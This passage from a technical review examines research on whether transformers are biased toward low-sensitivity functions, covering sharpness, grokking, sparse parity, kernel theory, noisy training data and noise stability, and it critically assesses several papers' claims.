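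The last result is especially relevant because those ViTs came from the same code library as ViT-simple. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested them on common image corruptions and found an even less clear trend. So if low sensitivity makes ViTs robust to corruption, flatness is probably not the reason.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Lintilhac and Shaikh varied the function to be learned, while Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the training on a fixed task. Harder functions can have sharper solutions and larger errors even if sharpness doesn't help predict which of two networks trained on the same images will have the smaller error.

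Later papers suggest that the problem may lie in how people measure sharpness. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing measures fail for transformers because many changes to the attention weights leave the network's output the same. For example, one can double an attention layer's query weights and halve its key weights, since only their product matters. After accounting for such symmetries, they found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization in transformers for images and text. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a different measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization in ResNets and a simple ViT.

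*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) again found classical sharpness to be an unreliable predictor of generalization for GPT-2. Under the AdamW optimizer, it had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss. ShOp and ShPred are closer to classical sharpness than to the newer measures, because they add noise of the same size to every weight and ignore the symmetries of attention. Their decline is therefore weak evidence of better generalization.

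### Grokking

Vasudeva and colleagues also tracked sensitivity during training. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches it, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Such a network first memorizes the training examples and only much later learns to add pairs it hasn't seen. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer does this addition by representing numbers as angles on a circle and using trigonometry to add the angles, which makes the sum wrap around at 113.

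Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the embeddings of the numbers. They divide the training into four phases, of which the first three take their names from Nanda's analysis:

| Epochs | Phase | Sensitivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | Memorization | Falls sharply | Rises somewhat but stays low |
| 500 to 3,000 | Circuit formation | Rises | Low and flat |
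| 3,000 to 9,800 | Cleanup | Falls smoothly | Low and flat |
| After 9,800 | Noise reduction | Rises, then falls | High |

The best evidence that sensitivity measures progress comes from the cleanup phase. Sensitivity kept falling for 6,800 epochs while training accuracy, test accuracy and the overall size of the weights barely changed, so it reflected a change in the network that the other measures didn't show.

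Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the fall in sensitivity to the network starting to use trigonometric features, and the later bump to those features being fragile at first. This explanation is uncertain because they plot only accuracy, sensitivity and weight size, none of which detects such features directly.

The rise between epochs 500 and 3,000 may also have a simpler cause, because the weights shrank dramatically during that time. If the embeddings shrank too, noise of a fixed size would have disturbed them more, even if the network still solved the task in the same way. Vasudeva and colleagues normalized the embeddings in the text experiments to avoid this problem, but they don't mention doing so here.

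### Sparse parity

Sensitivity can also rise as a network makes progress. In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sparse parity, with 4 hidden bits out of 40 and between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. They measured normalized average sensitivity by flipping bits, so embedding size didn't affect the measurement. The correct function has a sensitivity of 0.1.

At first, training and test accuracy stayed near 50 percent while sensitivity increased. Sensitivity settled at 0.1 just as both accuracies reached 100 percent. This happened in all six tested combinations of settings. The network didn't memorize the training set first, so this isn't grokking, but here too progress appeared in sensitivity before it appeared in accuracy.

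Whether sensitivity should rise or fall during training depends on where the network starts. To learn sparse parity, a network that gives nearly the same answer to every string has to become more sensitive, but to generalize, a network that has memorized sums modulo 113 apparently has to become less sensitive. So a rise or fall in sensitivity is not in itself a sign of progress.

This limits the use of sensitivity as a progress measure for tasks whose solution is unknown. For sparse parity, one can calculate the target sensitivity of 0.1 in advance and see how close the network is. Modular addition has no such target, because the effect of the noise depends on the embeddings the network learns. At epoch 2,000 of that run, sensitivity was rising while test accuracy stayed flat, and an observer couldn't have told from the curve whether the network was getting closer to a general solution. Vasudeva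 and colleagues could mark the phases because they already knew when the test accuracy had jumped.

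## How to judge whether the bias is real and when it does harm

### What the paper's own theorem covers

The experiments so far compare a handful of trained networks, so the pattern could come from the particular models or settings. A proof about transformers in general would be stronger evidence. Vasudeva and colleagues offer one for bit strings, in the limit where the network becomes infinitely wide.

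In that limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, y), measures how much a training step on input x changes the output at input y. The network learns certain component functions, the eigenfunctions of K, independently, each at a speed determined by its eigenvalue μ. If the training data cover all inputs and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the remaining error in a component by 1 − ημ. At η = 1, for example, 50 steps reduce the error to 0.5 percent of its initial value for a component with μ = 0.1, but only to 95 percent for one with μ = 0.001.

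According to the proposition, the eigenfunctions for a transformer are the products of bits that make up a Boolean function's polynomial. The eigenvalue of a product depends only on its degree:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

So the network learns a product of two bits at least as fast as a product of four. (The sentence that introduces this result in the paper has eigenvalues that "do not decrease" with degree, which is a slip.)

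This is a weak form of spectral bias. It gives no order between odd and even degrees, and it allows ties, so a higher degree need not be slower. It covers linear attention but not softmax attention. It also doesn't distinguish transformers from other networks, because the ordering comes from a theorem that Greg Yang and Hadi Salman stated for MLPs in 2020.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The theorem for MLPs requires K(x, y) to depend only on how many bits x and y have in common. Vasudeva and colleagues write that this "can easily be shown" for transformers, but the attention formula they use compares individual tokens. For one attention layer followed by a readout with separate weights for each token, it makes K proportional to

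(x·y) × Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·yⱼ)²

where xᵢ and yⱼ are tokens. Let x consist of two tokens of four bits each, all +1, and let y differ from it in two bits. If both of these bits are in the same token, the sum is 32. If there is one in each token, the sum is 16. K therefore differs by a factor of two even though x and y have six bits in common in both cases. The proposition probably needs a further assumption about how bits form tokens.

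### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) provides stronger theory for transformers with softmax and finite width. Its argument starts from the fact that attention averages over positions, so flipping one of n bits tends to shift the result by only about 1/n. But parity changes with every flip, so a transformer that computes it must amplify tiny differences. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a token's internal vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which makes small differences large when that standard deviation is close to zero.

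Hahn and Rofin prove that a more sensitive function needs either larger weights or more of this amplification. Such a solution is fragile, because a small random change to the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero and the amplification collapses. They measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. If the outputs are +1 or −1 and the width is more than 12 times the number of layers, then for long inputs

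sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

This holds for any change to the weights, however small, provided the input is long enough. For parity, the bound is close to 1, the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority, the bound goes to zero because average sensitivity grows only like √n.

Experiments at short lengths agree with this. On strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for transformers trained on parity. For transformers trained on majority or on copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also labelled strings of 10 bits with random functions and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Over all 1,024 strings, the functions these transformers computed were less sensitive than the random functions. When new transformers learned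 both kinds of function in full, those that learned the less sensitive functions had flatter minima.

The theory also explains why parity becomes easy when a transformer writes down intermediate results. If it records the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two values, the previous parity and the new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness for this method even at lengths of around 300.

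The argument from sharp minima to a bias in training assumes that training favours flat minima. Hahn and Rofin don't prove this assumption, and their theorem covers only encoders like RoBERTa, not models like GPT-2. Lintilhac and Shaikh also assume it. They prove an upper bound on test error for a network that fits the training data, is at least as flat as their hand-built transformer, and has weights at least as small. The bound rises with the number and degree of the target function's terms. For ten terms of degree 2 on 20 bits, it becomes informative at 8,192 examples with part of it estimated by experiment, while the fully proved version needs about 2 billion.

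These results explain transformers' trouble with parity much better than they explain the differences on images. Hahn and Rofin's bound uses normalized average sensitivity, and ResNet-18's token-wise sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was only 0.08. Even if the theorem carried over to images, a transformer could compute an equally sensitive function at a sharpness of about 0.08, so the bound does little to explain why ViT-small's sensitivity was only 0.005.

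### Is it only a matter of counting?

A network with random weights might compute insensitive functions simply because most functions are insensitive. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, address this by counting the strings on which no single flip changes the output. They prove that a transformer with random weights, D dimensions and L layers almost surely has at least

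N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length N, once N is large enough. With 128 dimensions and 4 layers, the exponent is about 10.9.

For comparison, they take a Boolean function whose outputs are independent coin flips. A string is insensitive only if all N neighbours have the same output as it does, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ strings, so on average one is insensitive, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. For a random transformer, that chance is 100 percent. The numbers of insensitive strings differ even more, with about one for the coin-flip function and a power of N for the transformer. So the bias is real and not an effect of counting, which would favour sensitive functions because a typical Boolean function has a normalized average sensitivity of about 0.5.

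However, this comparison is between transformers and random functions, not other networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that random LSTMs also fall below 0.5.

The theorem implies that functions with too few insensitive strings occupy zero volume in the space of weights, much as a line has no area in a plane, so random weights will almost surely not produce one. Parity is such a function, but so is FIRST, which copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. According to Kövér and colleagues, FIRST is therefore unlearnable for long enough inputs, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. The theorem doesn't exclude majority, which has exponentially many insensitive strings, even though its average sensitivity is higher than FIRST's, at about 8 for inputs of length 100.

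In practice, transformers learn both functions. Kövér and colleagues trained 50 transformers on each, using strings of 100 bits, and all of them learned their function perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The theorem doesn't establish how long the inputs must be before FIRST becomes a problem. Zero volume is also a weaker obstacle for gradient descent, which searches for a solution, than for random drawing.

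Such limits can be far from practice. Implementations of layer normalization add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this constant, a transformer can't compute majority, or any other function whose answer varies, with a fixed margin of confidence on very long inputs.

### When the bias does harm

Low sensitivity protects a model against noise that appears after training. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied noise in the training inputs instead. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped each bit of the string with probability p, trained a model on the noisy strings with their original labels, and tested whether it had learned the original function.

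Transformers learned some functions from noisy data better than LSTMs did. In one task, models trained on 2,000 strings of 20 to 50 bits had to output the majority value of 3 or 5 of those bits, without being told which ones counted. Both architectures learned this reliably without noise, but with modest noise the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. When the task was to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 20, most noisy runs failed for both architectures, but transformers succeeded more often than LSTMs, which hardly ever did.

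Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are unusual, however, because the original function is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. With p = 0.25, for example, the best prediction for a function that is true only if three particular bits are all 1 is always "false", which has a sensitivity of zero. Even when all three bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 in the clean string is only 0.75³, or 42 percent.

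Peters and colleagues prove that noise has this simplifying effect on average. A random function of many bits has a normalized sensitivity of 0.5, but the best predictor of it from noisy inputs has a sensitivity of about 0.34 at p = 0.2 and 0.24 at p = 0.3. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of their inputs. The inputs were 10-bit strings in which 5 to 7 bits mattered. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings with little overfitting, but they typically failed to learn the original function. They succeeded only when that function was about as sensitive as the best noisy predictor and about as accurate on noisy data.

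This alone doesn't implicate the simplicity bias, since any model that predicts noisy data well will miss the original function if another function predicts them better. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target that is almost as accurate on noisy data as the best predictor but more sensitive. They chose a function of 8 hidden bits among 14, with p = 0.2. Working out both rules from their definition gives:

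| Rule | True when the number of 1s is | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 or 4 | 3.5 | 62.0% | 100% |
| Best noisy predictor | 2, 3 or 4 | 2.6 | 62.4% | 89.1% |

Transformers moved toward the simpler rule, while LSTMs overfitted the training data. Peters and colleagues then subtracted λ times the model's sensitivity from the loss, which rewards sensitive functions. Their abstract describes this penalty backwards. With λ = 1, transformers could learn the target, but only a narrow range of λ worked. The reward didn't help when the target was the majority function on 4 bits and p = 0.32, where the best noisy predictor is much more accurate than the target.

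The experiment shows that pushing a transformer toward sensitivity can change which rule it learns. It is less clear that simplicity bias caused the transformer to learn the simpler rule, because that rule is 0.4 points more accurate on noisy strings, so minimizing the loss could favor it without any bias. The problem also requires a lot of noise, since the original function was usually the best predictor on noisy strings too when fewer than about 10 percent of bits were flipped.

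Simplicity bias can also do harm when the training data are clean. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Shah and others, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, which used artificial data with a simple and a complex feature that predict the label equally well. Networks relied heavily on the simple one. If that feature later stops predicting the label, such a network will fail even though its training data contained an alternative. Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, so their result doesn't directly concern sensitivity. Vasudeva and Sharan published earlier work with Shahabi, in 2023, on reducing simplicity bias.

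### Is average sensitivity the right measure?

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) object that average sensitivity was made for bits and has no natural equivalent for real-valued inputs. They also object that it doesn't explain why language models depend mostly on a few tokens.

For the second objection, Haris and colleagues measured how strongly the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma responds to tiny changes in each token of a 256-token input. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. Haris and colleagues contrast this with a theorem that allows up to 1,024 such tokens, which is misleading because at most 10 tokens can each have a tenth of any total. Still, average sensitivity adds up the influence of all positions, so it can't show whether the influence is concentrated or spread out.

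The finding seems to contradict the nearly uniform sensitivity across positions that Vasudeva and colleagues reported for RoBERTa, but their RoBERTa was a small model trained from scratch, whereas Haris and colleagues studied widely used language models. Haris and colleagues also used a different measure, gradients, which can be large even where no prediction changes. Their finding that the first and last tokens were most influential fits the earlier peaks at RoBERTa's opening marker and GPT-2's greater sensitivity to recent tokens.

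As an alternative, Haris and colleagues propose noise stability, which perturbs all inputs at once:

Stab(f) = E[f(X) · f(Y)], with Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

X and Z are independent Gaussian inputs, and ρ controls how similar Y is to X. On bit strings, the equivalent is the quantity Q from the proof about changed predictions. Noise stability avoids the first objection because it works for real-valued inputs and is still exactly linked to a function's low- and high-degree components. It also gave upper bounds on the high-degree part of four language models that were two to ten times lower than the bounds from average sensitivity.

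Switching to noise stability doesn't answer the second objection. The functions x₁ and (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n have the same noise stability because both contain only terms of degree 1, yet the first depends on a single input and the second depends equally on all of them. The switch would also weaken the case that transformers are special, because the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank so much when the noise covered the whole image.

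Haris and colleagues also used noise stability in training, by rewarding a transformer for giving similar outputs on an input and a partly randomized copy. On addition modulo 113, the model then generalized after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. They report a similar speed-up on sparse parity with noisy labels, and about 75 percent fewer iterations to reach high accuracy in predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. But each iteration needs an extra forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, which is the usual estimate, this adds at least a third to the computation. That would cancel nearly all of the gain on modular addition but leave most of the gain on text.

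Peters and colleagues helped transformers by rewarding sensitivity, and Haris and colleagues by rewarding stability. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Sparse parity over 2 or 3 bits has a low-sensitivity solution, so rewarding stability helps transformers find it. The trap function was more sensitive than the rule that transformers preferred, which is why rewarding sensitivity helped there.
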